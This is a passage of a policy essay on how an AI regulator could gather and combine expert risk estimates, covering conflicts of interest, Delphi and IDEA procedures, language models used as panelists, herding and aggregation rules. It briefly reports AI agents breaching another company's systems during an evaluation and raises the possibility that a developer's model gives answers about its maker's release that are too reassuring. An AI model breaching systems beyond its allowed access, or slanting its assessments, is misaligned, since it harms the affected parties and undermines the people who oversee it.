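The UN's AI panel also takes a different approach to conflicts of interest, admitting people who work for AI companies and relying on disclosure. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* counts four members whose main job is at a big American technology firm. CTV News' *Filipina Nobel laureate, Canadian tech pioneer named to UN's AI panel* names two of them, Joelle Barral of Google DeepMind and Girmaw Abebe Tadesse of Microsoft. The United Nations' *FAQ* states that members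 must disclose every financial, professional or personal interest that could create a conflict, and that the panel's findings need no UN approval.

Disclosure to the UN doesn't help outsiders if they can't see it. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues pointed out in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (July 2026) that the report named the panel's donors (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) but gave no amounts, conditions or declarations by individual members. They said explicitly that this was not evidence of capture. They also observed that the report's emphasis on advanced AI and catastrophe matched the research interests of some of the panel's best-known members, a kind of influence that a register of shareholdings would not reveal.

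The critics also had ties. Dignum sat on the UN body that recommended creating the panel, and the site that published the article has received money from the Omidyar Network. The article discloses both ties, so readers can judge how much they matter.

In September, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) announced a brief on an incident in which AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating had breached the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Four days later, Ahmed (2026) alleged in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties* that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed the companies it was assessing.

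The UN's rules ask members to disclose interests that might bias them, so acknowledging a conflict doesn't amount to admitting bias. Any bias could also run in either direction, because a donor who funds an expert may have invested in an AI company and also pay for research into AI's dangers. The panel's brief was critical of OpenAI. The panel's immediate lesson from the incident was that somebody had neglected basic cybersecurity, and it also questioned, more fundamentally, how companies train AI agents. That makes a bias in OpenAI's favour less plausible, but it doesn't rule out a bias towards alarm. Published declarations with amounts and dates wouldn't settle the question, but they would give both sides the same facts to argue about. Tucker and colleagues note that the European Medicines Agency already publishes its experts' declarations in a searchable database.

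Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who co-chairs the UN's panel, is also a member of the EU's, so the two panels are not fully independent. If both reach the same conclusion, a regulator should count that as somewhat less than two separate opinions.

### Fifteen years of votes on American drugs

AI panels have so far made too few decisions for anyone to measure how financial ties affect them. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a much longer record. It asks committees of outside experts to vote on questions about new drugs, and it records their votes and financial interests.

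*Revisiting Financial Conflicts of Interest in FDA Advisory Committees* (Pham-Kanter, 2014) examined 15,739 votes that 1,379 committee members cast between 1997 and 2011. It compared members who had ties to the drug's sponsor (the company seeking approval) with members who had no ties to any company affected by the vote. An odds ratio of 1 means both groups were equally likely to vote in the sponsor's favor. The last column shows how each ratio would change a 50% chance of voting that way.

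| Member's financial ties | Odds ratio | A 50% chance becomes |
|---|---|---|
| To the sponsor only | 1.49 | 60% |
| To the sponsor and its competitors | 1.16 | 54% |
| Seat on an advisory board, for the sponsor only | 4.97 | 83% |

The study doesn't show that members with ties to both sides were unbiased, although the Milbank Quarterly, which published it, called the absence of bias among them surprising. The result for these members was not statistically significant, but its p-value of 0.48 implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.8 to 1.75, so their true ratio could easily be as high as 1.49.

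The study also doesn't show that the money changed anyone's vote. A company is likely to hire advisers who already think well of its drugs, and they might have voted for those drugs without being paid.

Later evidence is less clear. Cooper and Golec (2019), in *Conflicts of Interest on Committees of Experts*, found a weak tendency for members with conflicts to vote for approval under the FDA's own narrow definition of a conflict. Under a broader definition, members with ties were significantly less likely to vote for approval. Characteristics such as members' expertise predicted votes better than money did. An earlier version of the paper, *Conflicts of Interest on Expert Committees*, also found that links with advocacy groups predicted votes.

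Even a real bias may not change the decision. In *Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure and Voting Patterns*, Lurie and colleagues (2006) found that removing members with conflicts from FDA committee votes would often have made the margin less favourable to the drug, but would not have changed the majority at any meeting. If those members misreported, they did not change which side won. A regulator with five experts has less protection, because each expert has much more influence on the result.

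The FDA's experience is also less reassuring for AI regulators than it first appears. A drug company's competitors often gain when its drug fails, so an expert with ties to both the company and a competitor may have reasons to favor either outcome. AI companies are rivals too, and a delay to one company's model may help the others. But they may all gain if the regulator sets a high threshold for every future release, and an expert who consults for four of them then has a reason from each client to favor that threshold.

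### What advisers reveal when nobody pays them

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) presents the classic economic model of an adviser who knows more than the decision-maker, wants a somewhat different outcome and gets nothing for telling the truth.

Suppose the regulator has to choose how strict a model's safeguards should be, on a scale from 0 to 100. One expert knows the right level, which is equally likely to be anywhere on the scale. The expert has a stake in the developer and wants safeguards 10 points looser than the right level. The regulator and the expert each dislike an outcome in proportion to the square of its distance from what they want.

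If the regulator believed every number, the expert would always state one that was 10 points too low. A regulator who understood this would add 10 points, the expert would then go lower still, and exact numbers would soon mean nothing. Vague advice can still be credible. Suppose the expert says "strict" when the right level is above 70 and "light" when it is below, and the regulator responds with the middle of each range, 85 or 35. When the right level is exactly 70, the expert wants 60, which is halfway between 35 and 85, and so is indifferent between them. Above 70 the expert prefers 85, and below 70 the expert prefers 35, so the expert has no reason to lie.

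A bias of 10 points therefore reduces a 100-point scale to two usable messages. A bias of 5 points allows up to three. With a bias of 25 points or more there are none, so the regulator learns nothing from asking.

Vijay Krishna and John Morgan added a second expert in *A Model of Expertise* (2001). Both experts know the right level of safeguards, and the second speaks after hearing the first. If both want looser safeguards than the regulator does, the regulator does at least as well by consulting only the less biased one. If one wants looser safeguards and the other wants stricter ones, consulting both always helps. In some cases, letting them rebut each other can reveal the whole truth.

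Real experts don't know everything, so a second shareholder would usually still add some information. But a bias that all members share works like an error with a correlation of 1, so averaging their judgments does not reduce it.

Advisers may also disagree with the regulator without having any stake in the decision. *Opinions as Incentives* (Yeon-Koo Che and Navin Kartik, 2009) models an adviser who has the same goals as the decision-maker but starts with a different opinion. The adviser has to work to find evidence, and can hide it but can't fake it. Suppose the regulator thinks an incident is 5% likely. An adviser who thinks it is 15% likely expects a thorough test to raise the regulator's estimate, and so has a reason to spend three weeks running one. An adviser who also thinks it is 5% likely doesn't expect to change the regulator's mind and may not bother. The adviser who disagrees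 may, however, hide a test result that goes against their opinion. Che and Kartik show that the decision-maker still does best with an adviser who disagrees at least a little.

This may matter for the EU's panel, where nobody pays for an alert and disagreement with the AI Office may be the main reason to write one. But the model fits gathering evidence better than stating a probability. An expert can't fake a test result if others can repeat the test, but nobody can check a stated belief in the same way.

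### Excluding people or balancing them

The Irish Council for Civil Liberties wants to strictly exclude people with conflicts of interest. It warns in *The hazard of industry influence on the independent scientific panel* that AI companies will successfully challenge decisions in court if the panel isn't objectively impartial. It also argues that these companies have spent so much on think tanks and universities that the Commission can't manage the resulting conflicts. But that spending makes exclusion difficult too, because a ban on employees and contractors misses most of the money, while a ban on everybody the money has reached might leave few people who understand the newest models.

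Zenner would accept members with research grants or testing contracts from AI companies as long as enough others have no such ties and the group as a whole is impartial. A small calculation shows when this works. Suppose an outsider's error has a standard deviation of 6 percentage points and no bias, while an insider's has a standard deviation of 4 points and a bias of 3 points towards release. Suppose also that their errors are otherwise independent. The expected squared error of one insider is 4² + 3² = 25, against 36 for one outsider, so the regulator should prefer the insider if it can consult only one person. For a panel of five, the average does as follows:

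| Panel | Expected squared error of the average |
|---|---|
| Five outsiders | 7.2 |
| Four outsiders, one insider | 6.8 |
| Three outsiders, two insiders | 7.0 |
| Five insiders | 12.2 |

One insider improves the panel slightly, but a panel made up entirely of insiders is by far the worst. Similarly, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* would exclude people with direct ties to industry or government from the main committee but allow up to three experts with industry ties in each working group.

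The calculation assumes that the insider's bias stays at 3 points, but somebody who is deliberately trying to get the model released can exaggerate more on a larger panel. Adding an expert with the opposite stake won't necessarily fix this, because a low probability leaves far more room to exaggerate upwards than downwards. Suppose the shareholder on the invented panel believes 10% and reports 2%, while the expert who reports 40% advises a rival company and believes 12%. The other three are honest. If all five reported what they believed, the average would be 9.2% and the regulator would release the model. Instead, the average report is 13.2%, so the regulator wrongly delays the release.

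Excluding people with conflicts of interest can also reduce a panel's expertise. *Conflicts of Interest on Expert Committees* reports that when an act of Congress effectively removed FDA committee members with financial conflicts, the committees' average expertise dropped sharply. The loss could be worse for AI, because nearly all the people who know most about an unreleased model work for the company that built it, whereas many specialists can study a drug once the trial data exist. Former employees can fill some of the gap, but their knowledge of the newest models goes out of date within months.

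The regulator's best compromise is probably to treat insiders as witnesses. Anyone who would gain or lose from the release under review should not estimate probabilities, but the developer's engineers can present their tests and answer the panel's questions, and a rival's engineers can point out what the tests missed. The EU's panel can already hold hearings with outside parties and must publish the conclusions. Experts with older or weaker ties can stay on the panel if those ties are public.

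The panel would still lose the insiders' judgement, such as an engineer's hunch that the tests understate what the model can do. Access to the model and to unpublished material can partly replace that judgement, as it did in METR's review of Anthropic's risk report. The hypothetical regulator could refuse to consider the release unless its five experts get similar access.

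## Collecting judgements without pressure or imitation

The regulator's five experts need to exchange evidence without copying each other's numbers. If they don't talk at all, they can't correct each other's mistakes or share what only people in their own profession know. But suppose the regulator seats them round a table and asks each in turn for a probability, and the most famous speaks first and says 40%. A colleague who privately thinks 4% might then say 10%, either because the 40% seems to be evidence of something or because 4% now sounds reckless, and the regulator would never hear the colleague's original estimate.

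### Delphi, IDEA and SHELF

In a classic Delphi study, each expert answers the questions alone and writes down reasons. A facilitator sends everybody a summary of the answers and reasons, without names, and the experts answer again. Working alone at first prevents anyone from influencing the others by speaking first. Since the summary leaves out names, experts don't have to contradict a senior colleague openly and can change their minds without embarrassment. The written reasons spread evidence that only one expert had and show when somebody has misread the question.

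A facilitator who keeps running rounds until the experts agree will probably get agreement, if only because people tire. *Recommendations on the Use of Structured Expert Elicitation Protocols* (Soares, Colson and colleagues, 2024), a guide for healthcare decisions, reports that Delphi studies have set the threshold for consensus anywhere from 51% to 80% agreement. The European Food Safety Authority's version of Delphi instead fixes the number of rounds in advance and averages the final answers.

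IDEA lets the experts talk, but only between two private rounds. Methods Blog's *Who to Trust?* (2018) presents it as a combination of the most valuable steps from older procedures. The name stands for four steps:

1. **Investigate.** The experts clarify the question, study the evidence and privately give a first estimate. This commits them to a number before they hear anyone else's.
2. **Discuss.** They see how their estimates compare, and a facilitator leads a discussion of the reasons. This brings out evidence and misunderstandings that a written summary might miss.
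3. **Estimate.** Each expert privately gives a second estimate, so nobody has to give in to the loudest person in the room or stick to a position they defended there.
4. **Aggregate.** The staff combine the second estimates with a formula, so the experts don't have to agree.

IDEA also uses a four-part question. Experts give the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence that the true value lies between the two limits. The limits come first because people who start with a best guess tend to stay too close to it. The experts choose their own confidence level because people asked for a 90% range usually make it too narrow, as Cooke's space scientists did.

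Suppose the staff ask how many criminal groups will use the new model in a serious attack within a year. One expert gives a lower limit of 2, an upper limit of 20, a best guess of 5, and 60% confidence that the range contains the true number. To compare this with a colleague's 90% range, the staff can stretch each side of the range by 90/60, or 1.5. The lower limit becomes 5 − 3 × 1.5 = 0.5 and the upper limit becomes 5 + 15 × 1.5 = 27.5. This is a rough adjustment, because the expert's uncertainty may not spread out so evenly.

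The confidence question makes more sense for a number of groups, which somebody could in principle count, than for the probability of a single incident, which has no true value for the range to contain. The regulator should use IDEA's three-part form, which omits the confidence question, for its main question.

SHELF, the Sheffield elicitation framework, also begins with private judgements, but it ends with the group agreeing on one distribution, usually in the same room. If the experts can't agree, the facilitator asks what a rational impartial observer would believe after hearing the discussion. In one of Soares and colleagues' examples, doctors used SHELF to estimate how long patients with a blood cancer would survive after a new treatment, beyond the period an existing study covered. Talking until the group agrees can help when no single expert knows much. But it takes a skilled facilitator,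 and the agreed distribution may be too narrow because it hides disagreement.

Soares and colleagues found little or no empirical evidence for choosing one of these procedures over another, so the choice has to depend on the task. IDEA seems the best fit for the invented regulator. Its experts know different things and need to talk, but only one of them may have noticed a danger, and an agreed figure would hide that person's concern. If the regulator had only a few days, it could collect private estimates once and average them.

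### Nine experts on AI and ransomware

IDEA has already been tried on almost exactly this subject. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, December 2025) estimates how much AI helps cybercriminals. It models nine kinds of attack, from amateur phishing to espionage by states. Human experts estimated the effect of AI for one of them, in which moderately capable criminals lock a small company's data and demand a ransom.

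The team divided the risk into ten factors, such as the number of criminal groups, the attacks each group attempts in a year, the chance of success at each step and the damage. For each factor, the experts imagined five AI models of increasing ability. The team defined each model by the hardest task it could solve in a set of hacking exercises, so the estimates wouldn't go out of date with the next release. In each round, every expert made about 50 estimates, each with the four parts and a written reason. Between rounds, the experts met online, and superforecasters (people with excellent forecasting records) questioned them about their reasons. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) puts the time needed at up to a month of part-time work per expert for a single kind of attack, which may help explain why only nine of the 43 experts the team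 approached accepted.

The nine experts agreed much more closely on probabilities than on quantities such as the number of attackers, and they disagreed more about quantities as the imagined AI became more capable. This is partly because a probability can't go above 100%, while the number of attackers has no such limit. Some answers were also odd. One expert gave a figure that was a third of the one for a world without AI, and another gave the same answer for all five levels of AI ability. A quick check between rounds could catch both problems.

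Murray and colleagues also looked at whether experts gave wider ranges when their estimates were far from the group's average. They calculated the correlation between distance from the average and width of range for each expert. It ran from 0.08 to 0.8 and averaged 0.38. They treat a high correlation as a sign of sensible uncertainty. That is reasonable if all the experts have the same information, but an expert who has seen something the others haven't should be both far from the average and confident.

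Lorenz and Fritz (2026) report in *Scalable Delphi* that the second round brought the experts closer together, reducing a measure of their spread from 0.73 to 0.55. The experts moved towards the panel's average but didn't mention it in their written reasons, so it is hard to tell how much they learned from the discussion and how much they followed the group.

Nobody has compared the nine experts' figures with what criminals went on to do, and the team advises against using the exact numbers for decisions yet. In an earlier study by some of the same researchers, two groups of experts estimated the chance that criminals with AI help could develop a piece of malware, and their averages differed by 16.6 percentage points. A regulator with a threshold of 10% could easily get an average above it from one such group and below it from another, even if it ran the procedure perfectly both times.

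### 272 experts on 24 risks

A much larger study used Delphi in a form closer to the original. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, questioned 272 experts from 37 countries in three rounds between September and November 2025. The study covered 24 risks, including cyberattacks, fraud, unemployment and the concentration of power. For each risk, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years. The top level, "catastrophic", meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to, for example, democracy. Before the second and third rounds, the experts saw charts of everyone's answers and the written reasons, without names. All three rounds were completed by 214 experts.

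On average, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe if governments and companies carried on as before. With "pragmatic" efforts to reduce the risks, five remained above 10% and all 24 stayed at 5% or more. For weapons and cyberattacks, the average estimate fell from 21% to 12%.

These numbers are very high. The LEAP medians multiplied earlier implied about a 16% chance, by 2031, of an AI-driven event that kills 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The Delphi experts gave a 21% chance to one group of risks alone, over a shorter period and with a much higher death threshold. Some of the gap may come from the definitions, because the Delphi study also counted harm to rights and institutions and didn't require the harm to come from a single event. It also reported averages, which a few very worried experts can pull up, whereas LEAP reported medians.

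The way the team found its experts could also have raised the figures. Some nominated themselves. Of the 826 people whom the team invited by email or through colleagues and could track, 163 took part. Experts rated only the risks they said they knew about, so each risk was rated by between 34 and 163 people, and people who specialise in a danger may be unusually worried about it. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge all this, and add that their experts were risk specialists without a record of accurate forecasting. The team also described "pragmatic" efforts only briefly, so the experts may have had quite different policies in mind.

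Three rounds did not produce agreement on everything. For questions about who was vulnerable and who was responsible, the team declared consensus only if at least 90% of the answers were within one point of the median on a five-point scale and more than 60% were exactly on it. Experts often met this standard at the extremes, for example on whether users were highly vulnerable to a risk. The team did not apply it to the probabilities of harm, where experts disagreed most sharply about catastrophe.

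The study's statement on competing interests says that some experts may work for organisations with a commercial or political interest in AI, but that collecting answers anonymously limits the effect. Anonymity protects experts from an employer who wants a particular answer, but not against the bias of experts who want that answer themselves. It also stops readers from checking whether experts at these organisations answered differently from the rest.

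### Language models as panel members

Expert time is the main resource these procedures need, so several teams have tried using language models as the experts. Lorenz and Fritz, whose paper first appeared in February 2026, ran whole Delphi panels this way. They gave one model five personas, including a malware analyst and a former intelligence officer, and each persona estimated a quantity and gave reasons. Another instance of the model summarised the answers without attribution, and the personas then revised their answers.

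The quantities of interest have no known answers, so Lorenz and Fritz first tested the panels on something they could check. They hid one AI agent's score on a hacking benchmark and asked a panel to estimate it from the other agents' scores. Panels using GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 were wrong by about 4.5 to 6 percentage points on average, and their estimates correlated with the true scores at 0.91 to 0.98. Guessing the average of the other scores gave errors of 12 to 20 points.

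But when Lorenz and Fritz hid the names of the agents and the benchmarks, the correlation within each type of task fell to 0.30 on one benchmark and below zero on the other two. Most of the improvement came from restoring the agents' names. The panels evidently knew a lot about how good different AI models are, which is useful but different from knowing what criminals will do with them.

The panels' ranges were also less reliable than their best guesses. They contained the true score 39% to 80% of the time, depending on the benchmark.

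Lorenz and Fritz then compared the panels with human experts. On the malware question, where two human groups had differed by 16.6 points, GPT-5.1's estimates were on average 5 points from those of one group. In the ransomware study, both models' estimates were close to the nine experts' for probabilities but not for the number of attackers or attacks. The models did worse on sea level, where their median estimates of what melting ice sheets would add by 2050 in a fast-warming world were about half the human median. Murray and colleagues had similar trouble with quantities when they tried their own panel, based on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Its estimates of some quantities were up to 70% below the human experts', and after the team multiplied the estimates together, the human figure for the added risk could be more than ten times higher than the panel's.

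Five personas on one model are also far from equivalent to five experts. In the first round, personas on the same model differed by 2.4 points on average, while the same persona on different models differed by 4.8. After the summary, the difference between personas fell to 0.5, but the difference between models fell only to 4.4. In terms of the earlier calculation, the personas' errors must be very highly correlated, so a regulator that wants variety should use different models and look at their first-round answers.

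The most convincing use of language models so far is testing the questions. In the ransomware study, experts estimated the typical ransom that victims pay. The briefing gave the share of victims who pay, 30%, and the average payment, $550,000. Four of the five personas on each model multiplied the two and started from $165,000, the average over all victims, including those who pay nothing. When Lorenz and Fritz reworded the question, GPT-5.1's answers came within 6% of the human median. The invented regulator could run its draft questionnaire past several models in an afternoon and fix such ambiguities before sending it to human experts.

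Nobody has yet tested whether such a panel predicts real attacks, or whether adding models to a human panel improves a decision. GPT-5.1's knowledge ends in September 2024 and Claude Opus 4.1's in January 2025, and newer models may well do better. But two other risks would remain even with better models. Whoever writes the panel's briefing has a lot of influence over its answer. And a regulator that asks a developer's own model about the developer's next release can't rule out that training has made the model's answers too reassuring.

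### Why a careful expert may keep quiet

Human experts have careers, and most want to look competent, which gives them a reason to misreport even if they have no stake in the decision. In *Information aggregation in debate*, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2001) model experts who care only about looking competent. Each expert has a private clue about the truth, which is right with a known probability, and gives one of two verdicts, here "dangerous" or "safe". Later everybody learns the truth and uses it to judge how good each expert's information probably was.

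Suppose everybody starts by thinking that an incident is 5% likely, and that one expert's clue, which is right three times in four, points to an incident. By Bayes' rule the expert should now believe that its probability is

(0.05 × 0.75) / (0.05 × 0.75 + 0.95 × 0.25) ≈ 14%

The regulator would want to know about a 14% risk, because its threshold is 10%. But the expert still sees an 86% chance that nothing will happen and a warning will look foolish. So the expert says "safe" whatever the clue was, and the regulator learns nothing. In the model, an expert whose clue is right with probability r is honest only if the shared starting belief lies between 1 − r and r (here, between 25% and 75%).

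Ottaviani and Sørensen assume a decision-maker who changes course once the probability reaches 50%. In that case a single expert's silence does no harm, since a clue too weak to make the expert speak is also too weak to change the decision. Silence is dangerous in decisions about rare disasters, where a regulator should act on a probability far below 50%. Asking for probabilities instead of verdicts helps, because a year without a disaster doesn't prove that an estimate of 14% was wrong. But an expert may still fear that colleagues will remember the estimate only as a false alarm.

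When experts speak in turn, early answers can keep later experts from reporting what their own evidence suggests, even if opinion is evenly divided at the start. Suppose an incident is 50% likely and five experts each have a clue that is right about two times in three. The first two say "safe", which raises the probability of safety to 80%. A third expert whose clue points to danger still thinks safety is 67% likely, so also says "safe". The fourth and fifth do the same. If those last three clues all pointed to danger, the five clues together would make danger 67% likely, yet the panel would have unanimously called the model safe.

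The Sanhedrin, the supreme court of ancient Judea, had its junior judges speak first in capital cases. Ottaviani and Sørensen show that this order often helps but isn't always best, and that with five or more experts of similar ability, every order may fail. If opinion starts evenly divided, having everybody answer at once solves the problem. If it already leans one way, some open discussion first can be better. Someone with strong evidence against the common view can shift opinion back towards the middle, and others with similar evidence can then report it safely.

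Catonini, Kurbatov and Stepanov, in *Independent versus Collective Expertise*, reach a similarly mixed conclusion about whether such experts should confer before giving advice. Conferring helps when there is little initial doubt and does harm when there is a lot. Separate advice is more likely to be best if the decision-maker has a good enough safe option, meaning one with the same outcome whatever the truth is. In the invented regulator's case, most people think an incident unlikely, which favours conferring, but a delay costs $100 million whether or not the model is dangerous, which favours separate advice. IDEA, which collects private estimates before and after a discussion, is a reasonable compromise, although neither paper models it.

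### Votes on drugs and interest rates

The best evidence on voting in turn comes from the FDA's advisory committees. Until 2007, members voted aloud one after another, giving their reasons as they went. Since then, they have voted simultaneously and explained their votes afterwards. *Incentivizing Information Exchange Within Groups* compares transcripts of 563 meetings from before and after the change, covering 1999 to 2016. The share of questions that ended in a unanimous vote fell from about 45% to 26%.

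Most of this fall seems to have come from the discussions before the vote. After the change, members covered a wider range of topics, asked each other more questions and shared the speaking time more equally. When the researchers controlled for the wider range of topics, the estimated effect of the voting rule shrank by more than half and could no longer be distinguished from zero. They think members had to ask for their colleagues' views because they could no longer wait to learn them from the votes.

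The recommendations seem to have improved too. Drugs that committees recommended under the new rule were less likely to leave the market later for safety or efficacy reasons, or to need a boxed warning, the FDA's most serious kind. But this measure doesn't count good drugs that committees wrongly rejected. Congress also tightened the rules on members' conflicts of interest in 2007, so the voting rule may not explain everything that changed.

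Newham and Midjord (2019), in *Do Expert Panelists Herd?*, used the same change to estimate how often members copied each other. They modelled how members would have voted on their private views alone. They estimate that about half the members were willing to vote against their own view if earlier votes pointed the other way, but that only 9% of the votes cast in turn went against the member's own view for this reason. Temporary members were more likely to follow others than regular ones. This matters for AI because a panel that a regulator assembles for a single release has only temporary members.

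Simultaneous voting doesn't remove the influence of the discussion before it. *Does Seating Location Impact Voting Behavior* examined meetings with divided votes on an FDA panel for heart devices. Members whose seats made them speak later were more likely to end up in the minority, even when everybody voted at once. Simple imitation would have the opposite effect, because later speakers would join the majority. Early speakers may persuade most of the panel, leaving later ones to disagree with a majority that has already formed. Whatever the cause, a seating plan shouldn't affect a vote, and a facilitator can easily change the speaking order from one question to the next.

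Whether to publish what experts say is a separate question from whether to let them hear each other. In 1993, members of the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate committee learned that transcripts of their meetings existed and would become public after some years. *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC* (Hansen, McMahon and Prat, 2018) compares their discussions before and after this and finds evidence that publicity made members prepare more carefully but also conform more. By the paper's measure of how much members influenced one another, the better preparation outweighed the added conformity. But these were public officials who had long careers to consider, and an outside expert advising on one AI model might react differently.

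### Who should know who said what

The FDA ended voting in turn but kept its votes public. *Public and Oral Voting in FDA's Advisory Committees* (Urfalino and Costa, 2010) links this openness partly to suspicions that experts collude with the drug industry. An AI regulator faces the same suspicion about its experts and AI developers. If it publishes every expert's estimate under their name, journalists can compare the estimates with the experts' shareholdings, and careless experts risk embarrassment. But an expert who hopes to work for the developer next year may be afraid to put a risk at 40%, and one who depends on funding for research into AI's dangers may be afraid to put it at 2%.

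Complete anonymity protects both of them, but it also protects an expert who spent five minutes on the question or lied. If nobody keeps the names, nobody can find out whose forecasts were accurate.

The regulator doesn't have to choose one rule for everything. It could have a record-keeper outside its own staff hold the names, and tell everyone else only what they need:

| Information | Other experts | The public | Record-keeper |
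|---|---|---|---|
| Members' names and declared interests | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| First estimates | Without names, once all are in | Without names, after the decision | With names |
| Reasons | Without names | Without names, after the decision | With names |
| Final estimates | Without names, after the decision | Without names, after the decision | With names |

The experts can't copy each other's first estimates, because they don't see them until they have given their own. Readers can examine the arguments and see how far the experts disagreed. The record-keeper can later score each person's forecasts and check whether experts with ties to the industry gave consistently lower ones, then publish that comparison without names. The record-keeper should be independent, because an expert who wants the regulator's next appointment has as much reason to please the regulator as to please a company.

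The facilitator should also ask anyone who changes their estimate to write down which argument or fact persuaded them. An expert who moves from 4% to 9% after learning about a failed safety test gives the regulator useful information. If the expert's only reason is that the others gave higher estimates, the new estimate mostly repeats their opinions, and the staff can then consider the first estimate too.

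With only five experts, anonymity will be weak. If one of the reasons is about insurance claims, everyone will know who wrote it, and people reveal which answers are theirs in a live discussion. The facilitator can rewrite the reasons in a neutral style and present the case for the highest and lowest estimates, so that no expert has to defend their own number. Courts or freedom-of-information laws may also force the record-keeper to reveal the names, so the regulator should tell the experts before the first round exactly what protection it can promise.

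## Combining the judgements and applying a threshold

After the second round the regulator has five estimates, 2%, 4%, 5%, 15% and 40%. To turn them into one decision, it needs a rule for combining them and a threshold to compare the result with. It should choose both before it sees the estimates, because some reasonable rules would lead to a delay here and others to a release.

### Where the 10% comes from

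If the regulator delays the model, it pays a certain cost C. If it allows the release, it faces a loss L with probability p, so its expected loss is pL. A delay is cheaper on average when

pL > C, or p > C/L

Here C is $100 million and L is $1 billion, so the threshold is 10%. Weather forecasters use the same rule. Palmer and Richardson's *Decisions, decisions…!* gives an example with the same ratio, in which a precaution costs a tenth of the loss from bad weather, so people should take it whenever the forecast probability is above 10%.

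With a threshold this low, most delays will look unnecessary. If a well-calibrated panel gives each of 100 models a 12% chance of causing an incident and the regulator delays them all, about 88 of them would have done no harm. The policy is still right, because the 100 delays cost $10 billion and prevent about 12 incidents that would have cost $12 billion.

The rule assumes that a delay prevents the whole loss, that the regulator knows both costs, and that it cares only about the average result. If a delay removes only 40% of the risk, because attackers would often use a rival's model instead, it reduces the expected loss by 0.4pL and the threshold rises to 25%. None of the usual ways of combining the five estimates gives a probability that high.

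Other corrections lower the threshold. The panel's question covered attacks that cause *at least* $1 billion in losses. If nine in ten such attacks cost $1 billion and the tenth costs $6 billion, the average loss is $1.5 billion and the threshold is 6.7%. A regulator that especially dislikes large losses might pay $100 million to remove a 5% chance of losing $1 billion, which would make its threshold 5%.

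The question put to the panel may also omit some of the risk. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 22 specialists, who worried that many estimates of AI risk are lower bounds because they cover only a few scenarios. Comparing an estimate with a threshold may require an upper bound instead. If the panel puts the chance of a cyberattack at 8%, and the model also has a 3% chance of causing some other billion-dollar incident that a delay would prevent, the regulator should compare about 11% with its threshold.

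Roulston and Smith (2004) relax a different assumption, that people heed every warning. In their model, false alarms make people less likely to comply, so the best threshold can be higher than C/L. Unlike a farmer who hears a storm warning, an AI developer can't ignore a legal order, but a legislature might take away the regulator's powers after a series of delays that seem pointless. A regulator that fears this could raise its threshold to 15%. It should disclose the higher threshold openly, and not hint to the experts that they should give lower estimates.

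Other organisations will have their own thresholds. Zhu, Toth and colleagues (2001) describe each user of a weather forecast by the ratio of that user's costs to losses. These differences between users are a good reason for a panel to publish a probability as well as a verdict. A hospital deciding whether to buy backup systems can then apply its own threshold to the panel's estimate.

### Five numbers and four rules

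The simplest rules are to take the mean or median of the experts' probabilities, or to ask each expert whether the probability is above 10% and follow the majority.

Many forecasters prefer the geometric mean of the odds. It converts each probability p into odds, p/(1 − p), so that 2% becomes 1/49 and 40% becomes 2/3. Then it multiplies the five odds together and takes the fifth root:

(1/49 × 1/24 × 1/19 × 3/17 × 2/3)^(1/5) ≈ 0.088

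Converting the odds back to a probability gives 0.088/1.088, or about 8.1%. This method is the same as averaging the logarithms of the odds, so people often call it averaging log odds.

| Rule | Result | Decision | Result if the 40% were 20% | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 13.2% | Delay | 9.2% | Release |
| Median | 5% | Release | 5% | Release |
| Geometric mean of odds | 8.1% | Release | 6.7% | Release |
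| Majority vote | 2 of 5 above 10% | Release | 2 of 5 above 10% | Release |

Only the mean leads to a delay, and one expert's estimate of 40% is responsible. That estimate contributes 8 of the mean's 13.2 percentage points, and the regulator would have released the model if the expert had given any figure below 24%.

The geometric mean, by contrast, is sensitive to very low estimates. If the expert who said 2% had said 0.001%, the arithmetic mean would have fallen only to 12.8%, but the geometric mean of the odds would have fallen to 1.9%. If one expert had said exactly 0%, the geometric mean would have been zero, whatever the other four said.

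### When to average, and what to average

*Average probabilities, not log odds*, an online essay, argues for using the mean when one expert is right and nobody knows which. Each of the five experts then has a one-in-five chance of being right, so the combined probability is the mean of their estimates, 13.2%. The mean also fits the regulator's costs. The five estimates imply expected losses of $20 million, $40 million, $50 million, $150 million and $400 million, which average $132 million, the same as the expected loss at 13.2%.

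Averaging log odds can also give probabilities that don't add up to 100%. In the essay's example, exactly one of three outcomes must happen, and three experts each give 50% to a different outcome and 25% to each of the other two. The log-odds rule gives each outcome 32.5%, for a total of 97.5%. A regulator that split its question into several kinds of incident could therefore get a different total from the same beliefs.

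Two readers of the essay gave examples in which ten people give the same ten estimates but the right answer differs. In the first, nine people say that a lottery ticket has a 1 in 100 million chance of winning, and the tenth says 1 in 10. The mean is about 1 in 100, which is absurdly high. In the second, the ten people estimate the chance that you will catch a virus containing a certain genetic sequence within a year. Nine base their estimates on the length of the sequence. The tenth is the one to believe, because they have looked it up and found it in every known variant of the virus that causes COVID-19. No formula that uses only the numbers can be right both times, so the regulator has to read the reasons behind the 40%.

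The best argument for averaging log odds is its track record. Readers of the essay pointed out that on the forecasting site Metaculus, averaging log odds beats averaging probabilities on yes-or-no questions. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) describes averaging log odds and then "extremizing" the result (pushing it away from 50%) as one of the best methods known. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) cites two studies in which extremizing improved scores in forecasting tournaments.

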